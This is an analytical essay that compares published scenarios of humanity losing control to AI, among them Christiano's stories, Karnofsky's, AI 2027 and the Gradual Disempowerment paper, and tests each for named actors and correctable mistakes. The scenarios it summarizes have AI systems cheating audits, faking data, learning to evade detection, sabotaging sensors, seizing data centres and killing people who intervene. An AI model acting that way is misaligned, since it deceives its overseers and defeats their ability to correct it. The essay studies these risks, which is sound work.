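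Electric light in Britain is a useful comparison because people delayed it. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes cited the nervous small-town councils that held up electrification in Victorian England for many years. An 1882 law had made this easier by letting local authorities buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, on terms that put investors off. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Hughes concluded from such episodes that people can tame technology if they pay attention to it.

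Dafoe's mechanism can explain why the councils were able to delay electric lighting. Keeping gas lamps didn't expose a town to foreign invasion, and a few years' delay did it little harm. But the mechanism doesn't clearly explain why the delay ended. Competition with German industry may have helped bring electricity to British towns, but people also wanted electric light. When a technology is both popular and useful to a country's power, its spread is poor evidence for either cause alone. Japan is better evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, because many samurai strongly opposed the changes and lost anyway.

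Explaining technological change by competition is also a problem because beliefs can help create the competition. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences, even if the belief is false. If two governments each build a weapon only because they are sure the other will, their beliefs have helped create a real race, and an agreement that both could check might end it. By contrast, the threat from Perry's warships in the bay did not depend on what the Japanese believed.

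### What made the thesis easier to believe

Most historians never accepted determinism, and they generally treat technologies as products of society. The publisher's description of Smith's 1994 collection, *Does Technology Drive History?*, nevertheless notes how deeply Karl Marx's position has entered popular culture. The narrower versions of determinism did better because people could argue about them with evidence. Ellul's appeal to efficiency could explain the spread of any technique, so no particular case could count against it. Heilbroner tied his claim to markets and a period of history, Hughes tied his to the age of a system, and Dafoe tied his to competition strong enough to harm those who refuse. All three therefore had to accept that people could sometimes stay in control and give some idea of when.

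Christiano's story already contains Dafoe's selecting force, since states that slow AI down fall behind economically and militarily, but it is less clear about how quickly this happens. If waiting five years sets a country back about as much as keeping gas lamps set back a Victorian town, its government can wait until it understands the systems better. But if waiting would leave the country in the position of Japan in 1853, the government can do so only if its rivals agree to wait too. A defender of the story has to say which case AI resembles more, and why.

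## Rewrites that name actors, systems and decisions

Another defence of *What failure looks like* is that people have since filled in its gaps. Several writers, including Christiano himself, have published longer stories about losing control to AI. If any of these stories specifies who deploys which system, which decisions go wrong, and how the errors go uncorrected, then Ngo's objection applies only to an early version of the story.

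Ben Pace's 2020 summary was the first attempt at such a rewrite. Pace described crime that continues while the official figures improve, an economy that grows quickly on paper while nothing new gets built, and a Congress that becomes more popular but governs no better. He compared giving up the AI systems to joining the Amish, which most people never consider.

These details make the gap between proxies and reality easier to picture, but they reveal little about who is responsible. In Pace's version, "we" or "our civilization" deploys the systems, and nobody makes a particular mistake. To explain why nobody corrects the problem, Pace says that people may lose the ability to find out the truth for themselves. But a woman who has been burgled knows it, whatever the crime figures are. Pace would have to explain what stops her, or a local newspaper, from telling everyone else.

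### Christiano's second story

Christiano went much further in a story he posted on LessWrong in 2021, after Critch's post about the Production Web reminded him of a draft he had. In the story, machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. AI systems invest money based on audits by other AI systems, and defence contractors use AI to design drones. The American military no longer knows what a war would look like, but its priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China.

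At first people can follow all this. Later they can't tell why one robot design is better than another, so they judge the systems by their results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the products sell, and American cities survive elaborate war games.

Several systems then cheat, and people discover it. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city while people outside receive messages from it that everything is fine.

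People fix each of these problems by collecting more evidence for longer. They penalize the adviser if its profits later turn out to be fraudulent, correct the false audit, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install a hundred more cameras in case someone tampers with one. The systems learn to avoid anything that looks suspicious now or will look suspicious next year.

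The biggest rewrite is about drones that could steal, kidnap and extort without anyone being able to trace their owners. Governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable, and enforce those rules with a huge amount of surveillance and record-keeping. The rules keep people safe, but AI systems maintain them and no human understands how the rules work.

Warnings gradually stop being useful. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and eventually people can't tell the true ones from the false. When people investigate a warning, ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. Inspectors can take a factory apart, but they can't tell what the parts are for.

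For much of this period, people can still shut the factories down while experts work out what is happening. But a country that did this alone would give up its military power, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing that it would. Most people are also healthier, better educated and happier than before.

In the end the systems for detecting problems break down completely, and no report shows it. Machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

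Christiano still names mostly sectors, though he mentions Amazon and the Department of Defense. The two important decisions are to judge systems by results and to keep going without an agreement with China, but no board or minister makes either decision on a particular day. He answers the question about correction much better than he did in 2019. Grue_Slinky and Donald Hobson had expected AI systems to fail publicly and people to react. In this story, both happen, but each repair leaves the kinds of cheating that people can't detect.

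### The steps that readers doubted

Readers of the 2021 story could point to the step they didn't believe. One asked why a security system couldn't earn a large reward by reporting the plan to disable the cameras. Christiano said that the AI systems compete all the time, for example when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King go after the same customers. An AI system ought therefore to gain by exposing the others.

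Christiano replied that the plan couldn't look clearly bad to people, even after another AI had pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions between computer systems that would take too much computing power to simulate. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default expectation. The ending depends on it, because people would stop the plan if an AI could explain it in terms they understood.

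Wei Dai asked why AI-powered propaganda wouldn't drive everyone mad before the events of the story. He also asked why researchers wouldn't use AI to improve alignment, for instance by having systems criticize one another's proposals. Christiano answered that the researchers in the story do use such methods, and that the AI systems are still aligned enough to protect people from hostile persuasion. He imagined software that would read his messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have.

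Wei Dai then asked how the software could distinguish a friend who wanted an ordinary conversation about morality from one whose AI was slowly converting Christiano to an ideology. So a gap Christiano had filled in one sentence contained another hard problem. He thought this problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

Another reader asked whether each machine was misaligned or only the system they formed together. Christiano said that every machine was, but in an unusual way, since they have no secret purpose and keep trying to make things look good by the standards people trained them on. He considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story. He thought a version with influence-seekers like those in Part II would usually fail earlier, and that extra sensors would do much less to prevent it.

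The 2021 story is awkward to use as a defence of Part I. It is the most detailed account of how proxies alone could lead to catastrophe, but Christiano doubted the feature that keeps it separate from Part II. It also ends with machines seizing data centres and killing people, so the gradual part leads up to a takeover. Christiano had in mind about three years between a slightly strange world and an explosion of growth, and he thought a much slower course would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

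### Stories written to be criticized

In June 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo planned a workshop where people would write future histories and criticize one another's. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, gave examples of the criticism he wanted. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another was a request for a writer to explain why and how twenty nations had promised each other not to build AI agents. Both apply the questions about correction and decisions to a specific step in a story.

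The research group AI Impacts ran two small workshops of this kind. According to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), one purpose was to check that abstract views about the future, including predictions of extinction and proposals for avoiding it, have plausible concrete versions. Trying to write such versions is a fair test of a vague story, because if many people try and all get stuck at the same place, the story probably has a problem there.

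Passing the test means less, because the number of complaints is only a proxy for realism. The project's method was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat "until realism critiques subside". This proxy can fail in the way Part I describes. A writer can reduce complaints by repairing a bad step, but also by describing it in less detail or by continuing until the critics get tired. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, so the share of vignettes that end badly isn't evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

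### Training AI systems not to get caught

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, came closest to describing a mistake that someone makes at work. His story, on his blog Cold Takes, begins with customer service AI systems that sometimes give false information or tell people how to do something illegal. Companies train them to stop, and the problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.

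A few years later, AI systems do scientific research, and companies give them open-ended tasks, such as designing a car that outsells all others. Some systems fake data to make a new algorithm look good. Others steal money through security flaws, or form relationships with the people who train them to get better ratings. The companies again train the systems against the misbehavior they catch, and the number of incidents falls again.

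Karnofsky thinks this training could teach the wrong lesson. A system penalized whenever people catch it stealing may stop stealing, or it may steal only when it expects to get away with it permanently. To do that, it has to think further ahead about what people might find out. Taking control away from people would be one way to make sure they never punish it.

He then writes an argument between two people, A and B. A wants to build a model ten times larger within weeks, and has a chart in which incidents become rarer as the models become more powerful. B asks how A can rule out that the systems are just getting better at hiding. Specialists had spent about a week examining an AI that stole money, but they couldn't explain why it did so. B suggests lobbying the government to regulate every company, tightening security against foreign spies, and spending more on safety research. A rejects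 each idea because competitors would get ahead.

This answers the question about decisions, because a reader can see what A decides, what evidence A relies on, and what is wrong with that evidence. The chart counts only the incidents that people discovered. Anyone who thinks a sensible company would behave differently can point to the line of the conversation where it would.

Karnofsky is less convincing about what happens next. He describes a huge theft from a bank whose own AI systems had switched off its security, and a new AI-rights party that takes over a small country. Many people demand an immediate halt. Others object that their country must stay ahead and that "it's just too late" anyway, because by the time anyone diagnoses an incident, developers have already improved on the system that caused it. But governments would have strong reasons to act after events like these, and he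 doesn't describe what happens when one tries. He does say that progress might be too fast for so many warnings to appear.

### Losing control of obedient systems

The most detailed of the slow stories is *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) by the pseudonymous L Rudolf L, who describes it as deliberately extremely specific. It names real companies and gives dates, prices and numbers of robots. In the story, Anthropic finishes a model called Claude Epic in 2027, which the company's staff consider as capable as a human. They present it to senior officials, who don't see why it is such a big deal, since the earlier models already seemed very clever.

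By then researchers can apparently change a model's goals. They alter the internals of a model determined to write a sad novel, and it becomes just as determined to write a happy one. Most people involved stop expecting intent alignment to be a problem.

People lose control anyway. In 2033 the United States passes a law that stops robotics companies from selling most services directly to consumers. Instead, an ordinary citizen can borrow money to buy ten plumbing robots and get a licence to rent them out in one small district. The law is supposed to create small businesses, but the best-connected people get the licences, and a few families end up with most of the income. Elsewhere, rulers with robots and surveillance drones no longer need their people's work or fear a revolt. By 2040 robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, and AI systems hold even the top executive jobs. The people who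 own the robots and AI systems on paper notice little of what they do.

The 2033 law is very specific. A named legislature passes it for an understandable reason, and it fails in a way that economists would recognize. But *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* describes a different danger from *What failure looks like*, because the people in it mostly solve intent alignment. Its AI systems do what their owners ask, so its details can't show that Christiano's systems would escape correction.

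The scenario therefore has to explain why people with obedient AI would lose control. In it, each AI obeys its owner, but the combined result favours whatever spreads fastest. One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful. Another argued that preserving human values would cost a negligible share of such a rich economy, so competition wouldn't erode them. Christiano and Critch had the same disagreement about the cost of looking after people, and the detailed history doesn't settle it.

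### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with a small team of forecasters and researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its contributors, summarizes the plot. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and by early 2028 they are far more capable than people. China steals the leading American model. The two countries race, cut corners on safety, and automate most of the economy by about 2029 despite public objections. Misaligned systems could move against humans as early as 2030. If the systems are aligned, a few dozen technology executives and American officials probably end up with most of the power.

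"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its two endings depend on whether the company keeps using a system that safety researchers suspect of working against its developers. The scenario is therefore more specific about deployment and decisions than any of the stories of gradual loss of control.

Actors and decisions are easier to name when the crucial events take months, because a handful of executives and officials make the decisions and a writer can follow them from meeting to meeting. The short timeline also explains most of why nobody corrects the mistakes, since courts, elections and new laws take longer than the crisis does. A writer who expects control to slip away over decades needs to explain instead why thousands of organizations make similar mistakes and why people fail to reverse them through several changes of government.

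The team hoped that the detail would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. They didn't present 2027 as a firm forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had later dates, some in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

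Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) predicted the events of 2022, then predicted each year through 2026 by assuming that his account of the earlier years was true. Astral Codex Ten judged the result remarkably accurate up to 2025. But the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected it to do so in mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years before he expected. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he had predicted didn't arrive.

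Readers can find these errors because he gave dates. But the record mostly concerns what AI could do and how governments and companies reacted over a few years. It provides much less evidence about whether people would lose control permanently, which is the part of the later scenario that matters here.

### What the detail changed

| Story | Who deploys the systems | Wrong decision | Why it goes uncorrected | What remains open |
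|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, 2020 | "We", in every part of society | None in particular | Official measures mislead everyone | Why people can't check them against what they see |
| Christiano, 2021 | Manufacturers, investors, the military | Judging systems by results, and continuing without a deal with China | Repairs remove only the cheating people can detect | Why no AI could explain the danger |
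| Karnofsky, 2023 | AI companies and their customers | Building a larger model because recorded incidents have fallen | Systems learn to avoid discovery, and companies fear rivals | Why governments fail after serious warnings |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | Named AI companies, then states and wealthy owners | Robot licences that a few families capture, and leaving executive jobs to AI | Rulers no longer need the public | Why the owners of obedient AI lose control |
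| AI 2027 | A leading American company and a Chinese rival | Cutting corners on safety to win a race | Events outrun governments | Whether it could happen slowly |

The later stories answer much of the objection, but they change what Christiano originally described. Karnofsky's story depends on deception and power-seeking, which are already in Part II, so it fills in Part II well but doesn't show that Part I could end in catastrophe without them. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* leaves out the misalignment, and AI 2027 leaves out the slow decline. Christiano's second story stays closest to Part I, but it relies on an assumption that he found unrealistic.

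The slow stories also become less detailed as the danger grows. Karnofsky describes the faults of customer service software one by one, but in the chapter on humanity's defeat he offers several possibilities and says he doesn't know what the AI systems will do with their power. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* follows individual companies closely in the 2020s, but its author noted in a comment that it doesn't mention them in the mid and late 2030s. This is understandable, because the later years are harder to imagine. But Ngo's questions were about those years, and an account of which company releases which model in 2026 doesn't help to answer them.

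### The costs of a detailed story

Readers can waste a lot of effort on details that don't affect a story's outcome. In the comments on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, they debated whether robots would exploit the Moon before Mars, which programming languages AI would prefer, and whether anyone could test a theory of quantum gravity. One corrected the spelling of a painter's name. The story could have ended the same way even if the author had been wrong about all of these points.

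Other comments on the same scenario were more useful. In one passage, researchers learn to control whether a model will let people change its goals. One reader thought this would be a big deal if true, but worried that the models might just recognize the tests and behave well in them. Another complained that the problem is simply declared solved. If they are right, the scenario rules out misaligned AI without support.

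Detail can also make a story too easy to believe, as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied. Saffron Huang, whom Reboot interviewed for *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, thought AI 2027's very specific narrative obscured the research behind it and created an illusion, especially for people who hadn't thought much about AI. This criticism applies to the AI 2027 team's hope of making a short timeline feel plausible, but not to their other aim of getting people to say where they disagree.

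Christiano gave readers some protection against mistaking his 2021 story for a forecast by saying how far it was from what he expected. He thought alignment was harder in the story than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and guessed that it lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. These aren't independent, since harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely. If they were, the chance of a future at least that unusual in all three ways would be no more than 0.8% (20% of 20% of 20%). The calculation still illustrates how quickly a story can become improbable when each choice in it is only moderately unusual.

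Wei Dai warned Christiano in 2019 that a vivid story can also draw attention away from other risks unless the writer stresses that it is one risk among many. He had several others in mind. Groups of people might settle space and each build a terrible utopia. AI-run companies might merge until a single AI controlled a country's economy, and that AI might then turn on humanity. AI systems might also lock in a mistaken version of human values because this made it easier for them to merge.

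A brief disclaimer may not be enough. Wei Dai overlooked the one in *What failure looks like*, partly because of a formatting bug on the site where he read it. Writing several stories is better, and AI Impacts hoped that a varied collection would reduce bias.

Detail helps mainly by letting people find a wrong step. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that people currently have to understand an AI system quite well in order to deploy it, but that they might automate this work too. A listener interrupted to object, and Christiano said, "Great." Ngo couldn't have objected in this way to the "local shock" in Part II, because there was no particular step to object to.

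A writer can make the important steps easier to find by pairing a failure story with a success story. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* mentions two success stories that he wrote alongside his failure story, one with gradual progress in AI and one with a sudden jump. In both, success depends on many good choices by a leading AI company and by an organization that sets and monitors safety standards. Person A's company answered to no such organization, and A's main argument was that any company that slowed down would lose to one that didn't. A reader who compares the stories can ask whether common standards would have changed A's decision, and whether anyone could have enforced them in time.

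## The objection applied to gradual disempowerment

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, people lose control of the world even though their AI systems obey them, and readers asked how that could happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles at lower cost, they argue, institutions will stop needing people, and people will lose influence even if no AI system tries to take power.

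### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does. For them, a market or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned in this sense, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The other reason is that these systems depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they treat people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

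A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century. If AI does the work, most people will lose their wages, and companies will have less reason to make what those people want.

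Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace people with AI because companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind. Laws add to the pressure, since employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. The change can also start before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to replace translators won't spend years learning Japanese, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to buy the AI.

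The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can become, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could spread ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

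States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that angers too many soldiers may fall. Automated police and armies would remove this check.

| System | Why it has needed people | Milder outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They work and spend | People stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
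| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | Human art flourishes at the margins | AI systems use people in ideological conflicts they barely understand |
| State | They pay taxes, serve as officials and fight | Elections continue but change little | Governments treat citizens as a threat or a nuisance |

### How the safeguards weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state can't be counted on to repair an unhealthy economy, because the links between institutions can spread harm as easily as they limit it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

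Even a repair that works can create a new weakness. Suppose that machines take most jobs, and a government replaces the lost wages by taxing the AI companies and paying everybody an income. Citizens then depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, they can't pressure it by going on strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is more specific than *What failure looks like* about what AI would change. Zvi Mowshowitz and Tobias Baumann had raised that question in 2019, since companies already chase profits and officials already chase good figures. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these organizations have so far needed people, and that AI could end this. They also explain why several safeguards might fail together, which Christiano mostly left open. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies all work by withholding something the powerful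 need from people, so they could all lose their force if AI provided it instead.

Accounts of gradual disempowerment are less specific about the other two questions. They name the kinds of organization that would deploy AI and describe those organizations' decisions only in general terms, such as replacing staff or automating the police. They don't show a particular government or board making a mistake that a reader could examine.

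The best evidence for gradual disempowerment comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. These governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens, as the thesis predicts. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of the incentive that helped create them. And where oil has weakened democracy, a ruling family or a group of officials has usually gained the power, so these cases show how most people might lose influence but not how everyone could.

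The starting point is also open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. The government needed workers and taxpayers throughout that period, so being needed may protect people from the worst treatment without giving them much say.

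### What happens to the shareholders

In the forum discussion of the paper, one critic asked for more concrete detail. The critic began with three conditions that seemed likely to hold: developers would be able to stop their AI systems from telling serious lies, AI systems would not receive strong property rights before people were confident in the systems' values, and there would be no world war in which leaders thought it sensible to risk destroying humanity.

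The critic argued that while these conditions hold, the owners of AI companies will be human, will know what the companies are doing, and will be able to change it. The critic asked how shareholders would then lose their purchasing power. If people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods, the critic also asked, why couldn't a politician win an election by promising to stop it? The critic wanted a simple scenario, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Christiano had asked Critch similar questions about the Production Web.

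One of the paper's co-authors replied and mostly agreed with the three conditions, but thought people could lose a great deal of power without any of them failing completely. Companies can manipulate people without telling outright lies. AI systems might never legally own property but could still make most decisions about it, and the co-author expected the property condition to fail first. The co-author also admitted having very little idea what their own shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. An executive who notices something harmful can shut down a department, but rivals will keep doing the same thing.

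This explains how owners might lose track of their companies, but not how they would lose their money. The critic pointed out that shareholders today know little about the companies they own but still receive the profits. The co-author had also said that politicians already leave some obviously bad conditions in place. The critic accepted this, but expected that in such a case somebody, whether a shareholder or a corrupt official, would at least be getting very rich. The critic then asked again for a scenario.

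### The few people at the top

Another critic accepted much of the argument about ordinary citizens but doubted that it applied to everyone. Even if wages disappear, people who own capital will receive income from it, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. A small group of people could end up with nearly all the wealth, but humans would still own it.

A few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could ask truthful AI advisers what would happen next, and the advisers would warn them before they lost power. They would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make agreements easier to keep. The critic could not see concretely why these people would let competition or cultural change strip them of control. The critic guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment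 was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The right response depends on which of these outcomes people are trying to prevent. If a thousand shareholders are about to gain control of everything, a government can break up their companies or spread the shares more widely. Neither measure would help much if AI systems were taking control from the shareholders too.

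A defender of the paper replied that the critic had left "alignment" undefined. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, the defender thought people could still be disempowered. If it means that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, the defender agreed that the danger disappears. The defender also doubted that people could protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because this is hard while technology is transforming the economy. The English aristocrats whom Duvenaud described owned the land but still missed most of the new wealth.

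In another exchange, a defender imagined people asking a wise and honest AI how to avoid losing their influence. The AI tells them they need radical government reform. But other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it can't help with anything that might destabilize the state, and it offers them mental health advice instead. This explains well why ordinary citizens couldn't correct the problem, but not why the government's own leaders couldn't get better advice.

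The second critic came closest to providing the scenario that the first critic wanted, while trying to construct the strongest version of the thesis. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they have preferences of their own and spend some resources on projects that are worthless to people. Using the systems is still profitable. People who profit from them come to believe that the projects are worthwhile, and they buy assistants that don't remind them of what humanity is losing. Those who disapprove use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

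Each step has an understandable motive, and the critic found the result more convincing than expected. But the story depends on AI systems staying slightly misaligned for years. The critic thought this might be unstable, for much the same reason that Carl Shulman doubted the long middle period in Part I. Millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. They would probably solve it unless they were sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be a takeover.

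### Mowshowitz's missing assumption

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz strongly defended the paper and thought its conclusion followed from weaker premises than the paper used. He called gradual disempowerment the default outcome if people solve alignment and avoid earlier disasters. He was partly answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans had ever been in control and thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude against people.

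Mowshowitz replied that the thesis doesn't require collusion, because if AI systems compete fiercely, none of them can protect people from the results. He agreed that no single group had ever been in charge, but said that human preferences had still shaped most outcomes, because every system needed human cooperation.

Mowshowitz then added an assumption he thought Cowen had missed, which is that owners will set up AI systems to act on their own because this is more efficient, and owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. He expects AI systems to increasingly become independent economic agents that nobody owns.

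The critics had asked for this step, but competition supports only part of it. An owner who lets an AI run a company without supervision may beat one who checks every decision, but she gains no further advantage by giving the AI her shares. As the second critic pointed out, a person could tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when an owner wants something other than money. Someone who cares only about protecting forests might give an AI a fortune and instruct it to protect forests forever, since she doesn't need the money back. If many people did this and the law allowed it, AI systems would come to control a lot of wealth without breaking any rule.

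The critics also asked why people couldn't use AI to help deal with the problem when it appeared. Mowshowitz thought this was a fairly good plan once alignment was solved, but not one to rely on, because people might take irreversible steps first. For example, if companies had already released very powerful systems to everyone, a government might no longer be able to restrict them. He also warned that "gradual" might mean only a few years.

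### What the name covers

By then people were using "gradual disempowerment" to mean several things. *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, a short forum post, complains that some writers use the phrase for any slow loss of human power, while readers assume they mean the mechanism in the paper. It suggests saying "disempowerment which is gradual" for the wider meaning, and warns that people may think they agree about a danger when they are worried about different ones.

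A commenter doubted that this would work, because people tend to take a phrase literally whatever its inventors intended. Another pointed out that the words are unclear. A writer might call five years gradual while a reader expects more than ten, and "disempowerment" might mean losing all power or only a significant amount.

The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people lose control slowly because AI systems pursue bad measures of what people want. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, they lose it because institutions no longer need them. A police AI that hides complaints would be evidence for the first mechanism. A government that cut spending on schools after AI companies began to pay most of its taxes would be evidence for the second. Someone who counts both as signs of "gradual disempowerment" can collect many examples but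 still have little evidence for either mechanism.

One of the people who coined the term has also found it hard to define. About a year after the paper came out, this co-author listed *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, including evolution, capitalism, coordination failures and the loss of human skills. The co-author wrote, "I still feel like I don't have everything clear in my mind", and added that people, the co-author included, tend to confuse the concept with the paper's argument that it could happen and be catastrophic.

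One of the ten explains why people might use AI systems they don't trust. The co-author imagines a button that pays $1,000,000 to whoever presses it but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. Each person may decide the money is worth a small risk, but after 100 presses the chance of destruction is about 63%. The mechanism is clear but differs from the paper's main one, because the button would be just as dangerous if institutions still needed people.

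Two later works try to make the term more precise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human influence as a quantity between 0 and 1, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. This distinguishes temporary from permanent loss of influence, which matters for the question about correction. It doesn't settle whose influence counts, so the case of a dictator with AI advisers could still score high or low, depending on who scores it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and says one is needed even for military systems alone.

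### Attempts to supply a mechanism

Some researchers have tried to fill in the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the economic part of the thesis. In it, AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The chart makes it easy to see where a government might intervene, because the last step happens only if nobody replaces the lost wages. But the chart covers only the economy, so it leaves out Kulveit and colleagues' main reason for expecting the government to fail.

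In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In their account, people seem to watch passively as they lose their influence. Jedlička expects people to argue about what is happening, organize and fight back, perhaps even before the most powerful systems arrive. He also expects countries to differ, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways.

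He is right that the paper says little about organized resistance. Its main answer is that governments could use AI surveillance and automated forces to prevent a revolt, but this answer applies only late in the process, once those forces exist. People could resist much earlier, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

But resistance doesn't always correct an error. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects of both movements were often short-lived. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs and incomes depend on it. He doesn't estimate which side would win, so his argument makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't show whether people would keep control.

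*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the most detailed mechanism. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make this habit worse. Governments want to react quickly, and human deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay, so they hand more decisions to AI. An economist whose job is to foresee financial crises keeps getting moved to the latest emergency, and eventually leaves. After enough years of this, nobody in the government can question what the AI recommends.

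Sahoo puts part of this into an equation for human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change the AI's recommendations:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions given to AI − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An agency that gave every decision to AI and never used its own experts would therefore keep 83% of its capacity each year and have about 16% left after ten years. Sahoo based the two rates on research into outsourcing and the loss of unused skills. In the simulation, institutions passed the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a register where people can contest decisions, delayed this but did not prevent it. With other rates, institutions took from 8 to 50 years to pass that point, but they always did, and Sahoo presents this as a sign that the result is robust.

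The equation largely guarantees this result because it has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can never rise. Trying different rates changes only how fast it falls. Critch's variations on the Production Web had a similar weakness, since he changed many details but never let a government succeed. A fairer test would include rebuilding and measure how much of it is needed to stop the decline.

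Sahoo also compared the mechanism with American federal budgets. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell 39%, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. The percentages make sense as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined.

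Even with that correction, the comparison is weak evidence for the thesis. AI had little to do with federal budgets for most of those years. Congress capped much of its spending in 2011, which could explain a lasting fall without any loss of expertise. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find agencies that received money to rebuild their expertise and check whether they did.

### What to measure

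Kulveit and colleagues proposed several measurements of their own. For the economy, they suggested tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggested the proportion of popular content that people create, and for politics, the complexity of new laws and AI's role in writing them.

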